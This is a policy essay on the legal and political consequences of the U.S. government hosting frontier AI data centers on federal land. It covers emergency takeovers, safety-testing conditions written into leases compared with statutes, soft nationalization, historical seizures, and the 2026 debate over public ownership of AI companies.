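If the president declared a national emergency and the Army took over a 1-gigawatt campus for 30 days, the declaration alone would not make the takeover legal. Truman's order seizing the steel mills cited a national emergency he had proclaimed in 1950, and he still lost in the Supreme Court. The Army would need a statute or a step-in clause. The emergency clause in the Navy lease would not be enough by itself.

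If the Army had such a power, a court would probably let the takeover go ahead and decide later what the government owed. By Epoch AI's estimate, a month's use of the campus and its chips would cost the government about $0.7 billion, to be split between the operator and the developer. But a developer that relied on the site for its next frontier model might value the month at $1.4 billion, as the earlier example assumed. It would have trouble recovering the other $0.7 billion under *Kimball Laundry*, since few buyers would pay for another company's unfinished training run.

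The lease could also set a lower payment. The operator could accept that for its own buildings, but it could not waive the developer's right to compensation for its chips unless the developer agreed.

If the Army had no legal authority, the developer would have a good case but little time to win it. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but the steel companies waited 22 days for their first order, and an appeals court then suspended it. At that pace, the Army would have handed the campus back before the Supreme Court ruled. The developer could then only seek money, and the government might reply that it owes no compensation for acts nobody had authorized, which could leave the developer worse off than after a legal takeover.

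### A power claim written into the lease

If a base commander takes 40 megawatts for 14 days from a 100-megawatt campus during a grid outage, as the lease allows, no court is likely to forbid it. The tenant can't call it a taking, because the tenant never had an unconditional right to that power. The government owes only what the lease provides. At the price in Epoch AI's cost model, the electricity is worth about $1 million.

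If the commander instead takes the power while the grid is working, the operator could sue for breach of the lease, but normally only in the claims court and long after the 14 days were over. The main dispute would be over how much the government owes. If the loss of power had stopped a training run on the whole campus, the idle computing would have cost $33 million. The government would argue that it owes only for the electricity and that the other losses are too remote. Contract damages generally cover losses that both sides could foresee when they signed, so the operator would have a stronger claim if the lease mentioned training runs. The operator could avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance with the government on a daily price for power taken outside the rules.

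The developer would probably have to claim its own losses from the operator. Many service contracts excuse a supplier when a government causes an interruption, so the developer might get nothing.

### A law halting large training runs everywhere

If Congress banned all training runs above a certain size for a year, *Youngstown* would not help the developers, because the Court in that case objected to a president acting without Congress. The developers might argue that training a model is speech, but no one can yet be confident how the Supreme Court would rule on that.

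Developers would also struggle to get compensation. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, since the government had never occupied or used the mines. A training ban would leave developers with more than the mine owners had, because developers could still use their chips to serve existing models. In 2002 the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking.

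A tenant on federal land would be in much the same position as a developer on private land. It could claim that the ban defeated the purpose of its lease, but under *Horowitz* the government would not be liable for a general law. The tenant might have to keep paying rent for the year, unless the lease suspended the rent. It would have a good claim to damages only if the government had clearly promised to cover the cost of such a law, as the regulators did in *Winstar*.

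A ban that applied only to training on federal land, by contrast, would mostly affect the government's own tenants, so six of the justices in *Winstar* would probably have refused to excuse the government from its leases. Congress could still stop the training, but the Treasury might have to pay for any promises the ban broke.

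## Safety rules in hosting terms compared with safety rules in statute

No federal statute makes AI developers test a frontier model before they release it. An agency that leases out land for a data center could still require its tenants to run such tests. This would be regulation by contract, in which a government sets rules for a company through the terms of a deal instead of a law.

Governments can also regulate AI as customers. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon was in effect regulating AI, without a new law or public rulemaking, when it gave Anthropic 72 hours to drop its restrictions. The clearest attempt by a government acting as landlord came a year earlier, when it asked for more safety testing.

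### The testing condition in Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites for frontier AI data centers. It also listed terms that the departments had to include in the leases where the law allowed and they thought it appropriate.

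Any company owning or operating a data center on one of these sites would have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Its purpose was "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations on AI models" developed, run or stored there. The companies would also have to:

- follow government-chosen standards for "cyber, supply-chain, and physical security", including the security of model weights
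- report their investors, and keep out any that the departments objected to on national security grounds
- offer the government their models for national security work, at market rates or better.

The testing condition was fairly weak. It did not require a model to pass a test, or a developer to wait for the results before releasing the model. It also applied to the data center's owner and operator, and the order allowed other companies to do the work there. At Portsmouth, for example, SB Energy would have signed a memorandum about models that belong to OpenAI.

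The Trump administration stopped using the condition before formally ending it. In April 2025, with the order still in force, the U.S. Department of Energy asked companies about building on its land. The department kept the order's target of starting operation by the end of 2027 and said tenants might have to bear all the costs, as the order required. But its description of possible lease terms left out model testing.

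President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, with one sentence in its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The earlier order had been in place for 190 days, and agencies had apparently signed no leases under it. The new order directs agencies to offer land for large data centers, with military leases "subject to security and force protection considerations", but sets no condition on testing models.

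Some of the other conditions remain in weaker or different forms. For example, bidders for Army land write their own security plans, whereas under the 2025 order the government would have chosen the standards.

| Condition in Executive Order 14141 | Nearest term in later federal offers |
|---|---|
| Agreement on model evaluations | None known |
| Government-chosen security standards | The bidder's own security plan (Army) |
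| Limits on investors | Possible notice of new directors and foreign debts (Oak Ridge) |
| Models for national security work | Computing as rent (Army) |
| Plans to offer spare computing to startups | None known, though the Energy Department asked about sharing computing with researchers |

The unpublished lease terms could still include a testing clause. But an agency that wanted one would probably have told bidders about it, since testing could delay a model's release.

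### The rules that already apply to developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that a developer must publish a report before releasing a frontier model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

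New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, and a newer Illinois law have nearly identical transparency rules, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), though Illinois also requires outside audits. Neither these laws nor California's sets a safety standard that a model has to meet before release, and a company can comply by doing very little. Bullock's example is Elon Musk's xAI, which satisfies the California law with a short framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that stricter state bills have failed, while versions closer to what companies already do have passed.

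Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. This applies wherever the company trained the model. The act also requires companies to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving the software service RubyGems, and suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason.

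Two bills in Congress would impose federal safety duties on AI developers. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on disclosure and audits. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model, and an outside auditor would check each year that they follow it.

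Neither bill is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

The executive branch has begun to control releases without a testing statute. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to share certain models voluntarily, up to 30 days before other partners get them (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The order expressly disclaims any power to require a license (Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*). Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes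 that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

By August the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria," according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The administration finished a voluntary testing framework that month but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as de facto licensing. A testing clause in the government's hosting terms would therefore add less to its power than it would have in early 2025, but it might give developers a written statement of what they have to do, which they now lack.

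### One testing duty in a lease and in a statute

Suppose the government wants 30 days to test every frontier model before its release. A lease clause might read:

> The Tenant shall not let any company train a frontier model on the Premises unless that company has agreed to give the federal testing center 30 days' access to the model before releasing it. If the company releases the model without giving this access, the Tenant is in default.

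A statute could be simpler:

> A frontier developer shall give the federal testing center 30 days' access to each frontier model before releasing it. A developer that violates this section shall pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Both texts are invented, with a penalty borrowed from California's law.

| | Lease clause | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The site operator, and any developer on the site that signs matching terms | Every frontier developer the law covers, wherever it trains |
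| Speed of adoption | Once the parties sign | Often years, plus time to write regulations |
| Public visibility | The lease may stay unpublished | The text is public, and so are most regulations under it |
| Enforcement | Notice of default, then eviction | Fines, and perhaps a court order |
| Judicial review | Usually a claim for money afterwards | A court can often review the rule before it takes effect |
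| Change of government | Signed leases keep the clause, but officials can waive it and leave it out of new ones | Congress must repeal it, though officials can neglect to enforce it |

The fine is much smaller than the loss from eviction. Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt campus costs about $1 million an hour to own and run, so a developer racing a competitor might choose to pay the fine. Eviction without compensation could cost it tens of billions of dollars, as in the earlier example. Eviction would deter any developer that believed the threat, but few would believe the government would close a campus over a model released a week early. A daily payment that rose with the length of the breach would be more credible, and either the hosting terms or the statute could include one.

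The usual 60 days to cure a breach would also suit safety rules poorly. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers and then let the government test it, but it can't take back weights it has published.

The lease clause depends heavily on the words "on the Premises." A developer could do most of its training at the hosted campus, finish elsewhere, and argue that it trained the model at the second site. The agency could close this gap by covering any model trained even partly at the campus. It could also cover every model the developer makes, but that would be harder to defend in court.

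### Arguments for using the lease

The government can impose safety rules faster through a lease than through a statute. Under Executive Order 14141, agencies were to choose winning bidders within about five and a half months. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official up to 180 days just to issue the first regulations after Congress passed it. But the next president can easily drop a lease condition set by executive order, as the 2025 order showed. The testing condition would have had a better chance of lasting if agencies had signed leases.

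Officials can also tailor a lease to the site. They could agree with the developer on which laboratory will run the tests and how it will protect the weights, details that a legislature would struggle to get right. The Illinois law is worded too generally. It tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

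A statute can leave the details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the organizations that assess the largest developers and set rules on their conflicts of interest. This works only if the agency is competent and reasonably independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the federal testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to the White House. A lease that relied on the center would have the same weakness.

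The third argument is that a tenant consents to the rule in return for land, and can refuse if it finds the tests too intrusive. This argument is most convincing before construction. If the lease lets the landlord add rules later, as the Army's hay lease does, a data center operator might have to accept a new testing rule after spending billions. Even if the operator consented, the AI developer may not have had a real choice, especially if it rented the halls before the rule existed.

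### Arguments against using the lease

The main weakness of a lease rule is that it doesn't cover developers who train elsewhere. No frontier training is known to take place on federal land, so a testing clause in every federal lease would currently cover no frontier models. The clause could also encourage developers to avoid federal land, because a company that trained on private land could release its models 30 days sooner than a competitor that trained on a base.

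Supporters can reply that coverage would grow if large projects such as Portsmouth went ahead. A developer that had built a testing process for one model might also use it for its others. That seems plausible if the tests are cheap, but a clause strict enough to delay a release would give the developer a reason to keep its other models out of the process.

Another objection is that lease rules avoid public debate. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and consider comments on it, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to public property and contracts. An agency could therefore adopt a standard testing clause without consulting anyone outside the agency. The FRONTIER Act would require the normal procedure for all regulations issued under it.

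Agencies can ask for comments even when they don't have to. In April 2025, the Energy Department gave companies and the public 30 days to respond to its questions. A government can also keep things secret without a contract, as the White House did with its testing framework. Still, a statute would require some openness.

The parties to a lease can also renegotiate it in private. Lee and colleagues report that on the day the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said protected the same two principles. OpenAI had put protections into its technical design and arranged for its staff to work alongside the government's, instead of asking for contractual bans. The difference between the companies' approaches may be real, or OpenAI may just have had a better relationship with the Pentagon. Outsiders can't easily tell without the contracts.

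A government that hosts training compute could waive a testing clause for one developer and enforce it against another. The usual defense of this flexibility is that rules need to adapt as technology changes. Publishing the clause and every amendment, with any trade secrets removed, would let the rules adapt while making favoritism easier to spot.

### Conditions that go beyond the site

The Constitution limits what a government can demand in return for a benefit, even one it has no duty to offer. Lawyers call a demand that exceeds those limits an unconstitutional condition. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups it funded to fight HIV/AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. A government can decide which activities its money supports, but it can't use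 the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded program.

Under this reasoning, hosting terms could probably require a developer to test models trained on the site, but probably could not require it to publicly endorse the Pentagon's views on autonomous weapons. A requirement to test all of the developer's models, including those it trains on private land, is harder to judge, because it reaches well beyond the site but testing a model is not obviously speech. The developer would have a stronger case against the requirement if it also had to publish conclusions about risk that it disagreed with.

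A different rule applies when the government grants permits for private land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court held that the demand had too little to do with the harm the new house might cause. If the Army Corps of Engineers demanded access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the wetlands permit that SB Energy needs at Portsmouth, the companies could argue that the demand had nothing to do with wetlands. *Nollan* concerned a demand for property, so they would also have to show that a demand for access to a model is a demand for property.

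### Landlord or regulator

A government has more freedom when it manages its own property than when it makes rules for everyone. The leading case is *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbor required its contractors to accept a labor agreement that banned strikes during the work. Federal labor law generally prevents states from regulating such matters, but the Supreme Court allowed the requirement because the agency was acting as any private owner might to get a project finished on time.

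Seven years earlier, in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould*, the Court had ruled against a state that refused to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law. Wisconsin said it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Court treated the policy as regulation because it punished conduct unrelated to any particular purchase.

The same distinction can limit the federal government. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies not to sign large contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. A federal appeals court struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) because federal labor law allows companies to hire permanent replacements and the order was meant to change that across much of the economy.

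These cases depend on labor law, and Congress has not yet passed a comparable AI statute. If it did, an agency might not be able to impose stricter testing through its leases unless it could argue that it was protecting its own property. That argument would be easy to make for a clause about guards and locked doors, but much harder for one about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since that danger has little to do with where the developer trained the model.

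The distinction could also help a state that hosts data centers. Bullock discusses the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. If Congress adopted such a rule, California could no longer enforce a development law against everyone, but it might still put safety terms in leases of its own land. Under *Boston Harbor*, terms that protected the site would be the most likely to survive preemption.

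### Federal land where state law may not apply

Hosting on federal land can also remove some state rules. Some of this land is a federal enclave, where the state has given up most of its power to make laws. State laws that existed when the federal government took over generally stay in force unless they conflict with federal law or Congress replaces them. Later state laws usually don't apply unless the state reserved the power to make them or Congress allows them, as it has for workers' compensation and many taxes.

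In *Pacific Coast Dairy v. Department of Agriculture of California* (1943), California tried to punish a dairy for selling milk to the Army below the state's minimum price at Moffett Field, a federal enclave. The Supreme Court held that the state could not apply its price rules to sales inside the enclave.

Much federal land is not an enclave. Since 1940, the government has had to formally accept jurisdiction over land it acquires, and without that acceptance the state normally keeps its authority. A single base can contain both enclave and non-enclave land, so a tenant has to check the history of its own plot.

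Edwards Air Force Base appears to be the only site in a state with a frontier AI law among those that federal agencies have offered for data centers since mid-2025. Even if the leased land were a federal enclave, a developer could not escape California's SB 53 just by training there. The law's main duties concern publishing documents and releasing models, which the developer would normally do from its offices elsewhere in the state.

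The people working at the data center could be more affected. SB 53 protects employees who report safety concerns from retaliation, but California courts have rejected some state employment claims by people who worked on enclaves, including those of a Lockheed Martin employee at Vandenberg Air Force Base in 2000. A technician at Edwards who reported that someone had copied a model's weights might therefore have less protection than a colleague in San Francisco. State limits on a data center's noise or water use might also not apply if the state passed them after giving up jurisdiction.

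An agency can restore some of these rules by writing them into the lease. The Energy Department, for example, expected the companies building on its land to comply with state and local electricity requirements. A lease at Edwards could similarly require the tenant to follow California's whistleblower rules. The Air Force would then be responsible for enforcing them, and an employee might have no right to sue under the lease.

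## When control amounts to nationalization

A single lease could let the government inspect a data center, take a share of its computing capacity and require tests of the models a developer trains there. Shareholders would still own the developer, but its managers might have few important decisions left to make. People would disagree about whether to call that nationalization or regulation.

### Four questions about control

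Four questions help show whether a government's control over a company amounts to nationalization: who decides what the company trains, who decides which customers may use the models, who receives the profit, and whether the company can leave the arrangement and carry on its business elsewhere.

Under regulation, the company makes the first two decisions, within rules that also bind its competitors. Its owners keep the profit after tax, and the company can leave any particular site or contract but would still be bound by the rules. Under nationalization, the government owns the company, so it makes both decisions and receives the profit, and the former owners no longer have a business they could move elsewhere.

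De facto nationalization means that the government makes a company's main decisions while its shares stay in private hands. The owners still receive the profit, but the company can't leave the arrangement without losing most of its business. This matters because a company that could leave has, in a sense, agreed to each decision. For example, a manufacturer that builds only what the Pentagon orders is still independent if it could go back to making civilian aircraft.

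| | Who decides what the developer trains | Who decides who may use its models | Who receives the profit | Can the developer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain land tenant | The developer | The developer | Private owners, after rent | Yes, if it can bear the loss of the site |
| Tenant paying rent in computing | The developer, on the remaining machines | The developer | Private owners, after giving up some computing | Yes, at about the same cost |
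| Tenant under step-in | The government can halt training at the site but can't easily direct it | The developer, at its other sites | Private owners, who may also bear losses from the takeover | It can train elsewhere if it has the chips |
| Company with a government shareholder | Depends on the government's votes and vetoes | Depends on the same votes and vetoes | Private owners and the government, if its shares carry a claim to profit | Not by changing sites |

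How easily a developer can leave depends on how much of its computing the landlord hosts. In the earlier eviction example, a developer with 5% of its computing at a campus could survive losing it, while one with 60% there might not. Even the second developer is not nationalized if its landlord only collects rent, but it would find demands about training hard to refuse if the landlord began to make them.

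A step-in at that campus would come closer to nationalization, because the government could stop most of the developer's training for as long as it kept control. Britain's takeover of British Steel led to public ownership after fifteen months.

A developer can't get rid of a government shareholder by moving elsewhere, as it could with a government landlord. But the size of the government's stake is a poor guide to its control. A government can own a tenth of a company and have no say in its decisions, or own a single special share that lets it veto them.

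### The soft nationalization thesis

In 2024 Cheng and Katzke argued that the United States would probably gain control of frontier AI without taking over the companies, a process they called soft nationalization. They listed thirteen groups of policy levers, from reporting requirements, through licenses for large training runs and security clearances for researchers, to government seats on company boards. They expected officials to use stronger levers as worries about national security grew, and to stop once they had the control they wanted.

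Cheng and Katzke expected full government ownership only as a last resort, because a takeover would be legally difficult and enormously expensive, and the country might lose its technological lead. They presented this as a forecast, not a recommendation.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides a similar process into stages. The government first learns what developers are doing, then gains a say over particular models, and then brings the companies into military and intelligence work. The government seriously considers ownership only if all these steps fail or a crisis strikes. The article concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States.

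Events in June 2026 support that view. The restriction that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted it on June 30, after Anthropic worked with officials on a system to block the misuse that worried them. According to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, Anthropic also agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases.

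OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. It released the model more widely about two weeks later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

For a few weeks in each case, the government decided who could use a model. It did not choose what either company trained, and it took none of the profit. That is well short of de facto nationalization, although a government that could delay every release indefinitely would be much closer to it.

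Other events fit the thesis less well, because officials and judges also removed controls. President Trump rescinded the requirement to report training runs and later revoked the testing condition for federal sites. A judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to bar its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government control over developers was probably greater at the end of 2026 than in 2024, but it didn't grow steadily.

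The thesis is also hard to disprove, because it lists so many levers that almost any new policy would seem to confirm it. Banks and drug companies have long needed licenses and accepted inspections, and few people would say that the government has nationalized them. Cheng and Katzke may also have been too confident that a full takeover is unlikely. If officials came to believe that a dangerous superintelligence was a year away, they might accept drawbacks that look prohibitive today.

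### The drift argument

Hosting could lead to de facto nationalization without anyone planning it. The argument has four premises:

1. Hosting makes a developer dependent on the government.
2. Dependence makes each new demand cheap for the government to impose.
3. The demands accumulate.
4. No single demand is big enough to trigger review by a court or by Congress.

If all four are true, a government could end up making a developer's main decisions without any judge or legislator having approved this.

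The premise about dependence is the weakest today, because no developer is known to rely on federal land yet, and one that did could split its training across sites owned by different landlords. This could change if electricity became so scarce that only the government could offer large sites quickly.

Demands on one tenant could drive other companies away from federal land, even though a government seems to lose little by repeating a threat it never carries out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, writes that the restriction on Fable 5, though brief, made potential customers, especially in Europe, doubt whether they could rely on American models for anything essential. But an official who makes a demand may have left the job by the time the next site attracts no bids, so the risk of losing future tenants may not restrain that official.

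Some kinds of demands accumulate, including permanent ones such as setting aside machines for the Army. In the earlier example, a developer with 5% of its computing at a 1-gigawatt campus would lose $18.2 billion if the government evicted it without compensation. Suppose each new permanent demand costs the developer $3 billion over the rest of the lease. If it fully believed the threat of eviction, it would accept six demands and leave at the seventh. With 60% of its computing there, it would lose $39.2 billion if evicted, so it would accept thirteen.

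One-time demands have no such limit. After paying $3 billion, the developer has just as much to lose as before, so the same threat works again. A developer that expected this might refuse the first demand in order to discourage the rest.

A new administration can also drop its predecessor's conditions, as Trump did with the testing condition. But it has less reason to drop conditions that give it something useful, such as computing power.

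The strongest objection to the premise about review is that a court reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and blocked it within four weeks. But in that case Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms and suffered a public penalty. When the government restricted Fable 5, the company negotiated, and the restriction apparently ended before any court had ruled on it. A company that accepts a demand has little reason to sue, and outsiders would usually struggle to show that they had a right to sue.

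Congress may also pay more attention to ownership than to control. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a deal giving the government shares in AI companies would probably need an act of Congress. An agency could normally amend a lease without one, even if the amendment gave it more influence over training than a small block of shares would. So the premise about review looks fairly sound when the developer accepts the government's terms.

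### Whether past governments gave control back

President Wilson took control of most American railroads in December 1917 under a wartime law, because freight was badly congested on the way to Atlantic ports. The companies kept their property, and Congress guaranteed them a yearly payment in place of their usual profits, based on their average operating income in the three years to June 1917. The government decided whose freight went first, and the companies could not leave, so this was de facto nationalization.

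Federal control of the railroads lasted 26 months. Congress had required the government to return them within 21 months of ratifying a peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran the system, asked for five years of federal control, and the railroad unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress adopted neither plan, and President Wilson returned the railroads on March 1, 1920. The 21 months had not yet begun, because the Senate had not approved the peace treaty. But the war was over, and too few members of Congress supported keeping the railroads.

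After the government stopped running the trains, it still had more say over the railroad companies than it had in 1916, before the war. The Transportation Act of 1920 let federal regulators set minimum rates, approve new issues of shares and claim half of a railroad's earnings above 6% of the value of its property.

During the Second World War, the government seized dozens of plants and other businesses, often because of labor disputes. In June 1941 President Roosevelt sent the Army to a North American Aviation factory in California where a strike had halted work on military aircraft. The strike collapsed, and the government returned the factory in less than four weeks. Under a 1943 law, once a plant seized over a labor dispute was restored to its normal efficiency, the government had to return it within 60 days.

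The government kept seized businesses longer when the owner would not give in. The retailer Montgomery Ward refused to follow the War Labor Board's orders on union rights, and the Army took over its stores and warehouses in several cities in December 1944. The government held them until October 1945, after the war had ended.

The government kept company shares for much longer. In 1942 it seized nearly all the shares of General Aniline & Film, a chemical and photographic company that it believed was under German control. A Swiss company claimed to be the real owner, and the dispute lasted two decades. The government sold the shares to private investors in 1965.

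The two best-known federal stakes of 2025 have no planned end. In August of that year, the government converted $8.9 billion in promised funding for the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. But the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so formally it gained a share of the profit but very little control. Axios reported in July 2026 that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the deal.

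In June 2025, the U.S. government let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in return for a "golden share", which gives the government vetoes over some company decisions but no claim to dividends. It can block the company from moving its headquarters, cutting promised investment or closing certain plants, among other things. According to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration has already used this stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

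| Case | Control began | Control ended | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | December 1917 | March 1920 | The war was over, and Congress did not extend control |
| North American Aviation | June 1941 | July 1941 | The strike collapsed |
| Montgomery Ward | December 1944 | October 1945 | The war ended |
| General Aniline & Film | 1942 | 1965 | The government settled the ownership dispute and sold its shares |
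| U.S. Steel | June 2025 | No end date | – |
| Intel | August 2025 (shares, with little control) | No end date | – |

The wartime takeovers ended because their purpose was obvious, and owners could demand their property back once the government had achieved it. A shareholding has no similar end point, but a government can choose to sell. The U.S. government took about 60% of General Motors in 2009, during the financial crisis, and had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. Its stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel are too recent to show whether it will keep them.

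A 25-year or 50-year lease is more like a shareholding than a wartime seizure, since it isn't tied to a war or strike whose end would prompt officials to give up their powers. History therefore gives some support to the drift argument, mainly for powers that the government gains in ordinary times and without a deadline. It gives much less reason to expect an emergency takeover of a data center to become permanent, although British Steel shows that emergency takeovers can.

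### The 2026 debate over public ownership

By the summer of 2026, politicians and AI companies were openly discussing whether the public should own part of the companies. Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Companies would give up shares voluntarily, and the government could use the returns to pay American households a dividend. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not in talks to give the government shares.

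Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He argued that the public should become a partner in an industry with so much money. By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, which Tom's Hardware valued at about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share. Some investors told Axios that the idea looked like an attempt to win favor with the public or the administration. No deal is known to have followed.

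Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. A bill he released on June 18 would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million pay a one-time tax of half their stock. His main reason, given in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, is that AI builds on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should share the wealth and be able to slow the technology down. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans.

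The two proposals differ on the four questions. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would bring the government some profit but would not by itself let it decide anything. Under Sanders's bill, the commission could block most decisions that need a shareholder vote, perhaps including the election of directors who wanted to train a particular model. The bill also has rules to keep companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax. It comes close to nationalization, though it would leave half of each company in private hands.

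Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% of its value, or $350 billion, each year, which is more than $1,000 per person. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own half of the stock, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many of them do not yet make a profit.

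Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants the public to own half of the companies and dismissed smaller stakes as "tip money." *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues more generally that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends."

Opponents worry that ownership would affect the government as well as the companies. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government with shares might be less willing to enforce safety rules, because enforcement could reduce the value of its investment. A larger stake would give the government more power to stop a dangerous model, but also a stronger financial reason not to. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government that owned 5% would lose about $4 billion, while one that owned half would lose about $43 billion.

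Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a public stake would give the government a reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders's bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both full government ownership and smaller stakes. It argues that officials would start picking which companies and technical approaches succeed, and that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers. It also worries about free speech, because if the government held a stake in a company, officials could pressure it over its models' output. It prefers broad taxes or general rules for addressing AI's harms. The Illinois steel plant case supports the argument about political pressure, but the pressure there came from a veto right, and a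 small stake without such rights would give officials less leverage.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) favor full public ownership if the two companies fail financially. They argue that the companies may never make a lasting profit, because a new model loses its value within months and free competitors are close behind, but that the government should keep the products going because many people find them useful. They add that a public agency could refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and avoid duplicating expensive training projects.

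If the government took over either company, it would still have to keep the researchers. Schneier and Sanders would match their pay to the civil service's and accept that some would leave. Those departures could be a serious problem if private competitors survived.

They would also split each company in two. Research would go to something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, while local or regional bodies would own the data centers and run them like public utilities. The federal government could then own the developer without hosting its compute, and a city or state that owned the data center would have some leverage over the federal laboratory that used it.

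## The case that this leverage makes AI safer

A government's power over an AI developer improves safety only if it prevents harm that would otherwise happen. Supporters of hosting can argue that a host government could halt a dangerous training run, make safety a condition of using its site, and stop a few private companies from controlling very powerful AI alone. These arguments build on the older idea that computing is the part of AI development governments can most easily control.

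### Computing as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use computing power to learn who is developing powerful models, steer resources towards safer uses, and enforce rules. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computing needs physical chips, which officials can count and withhold. Only a few companies make the best chips, and governments can find a large cluster because it uses so many chips and so much electricity. The paper also warns that such policies could invade privacy and concentrate power.

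The argument that leverage over compute makes AI safer is stronger for control of chips than for control of land. Buyers can't easily replace the best chips if a country restricts their export, but a host can exclude a developer only from its own site.

Critics doubt that the amount of computing predicts danger well. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between the two is uncertain and keeps changing. Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing after training, which a limit on training would not cover.

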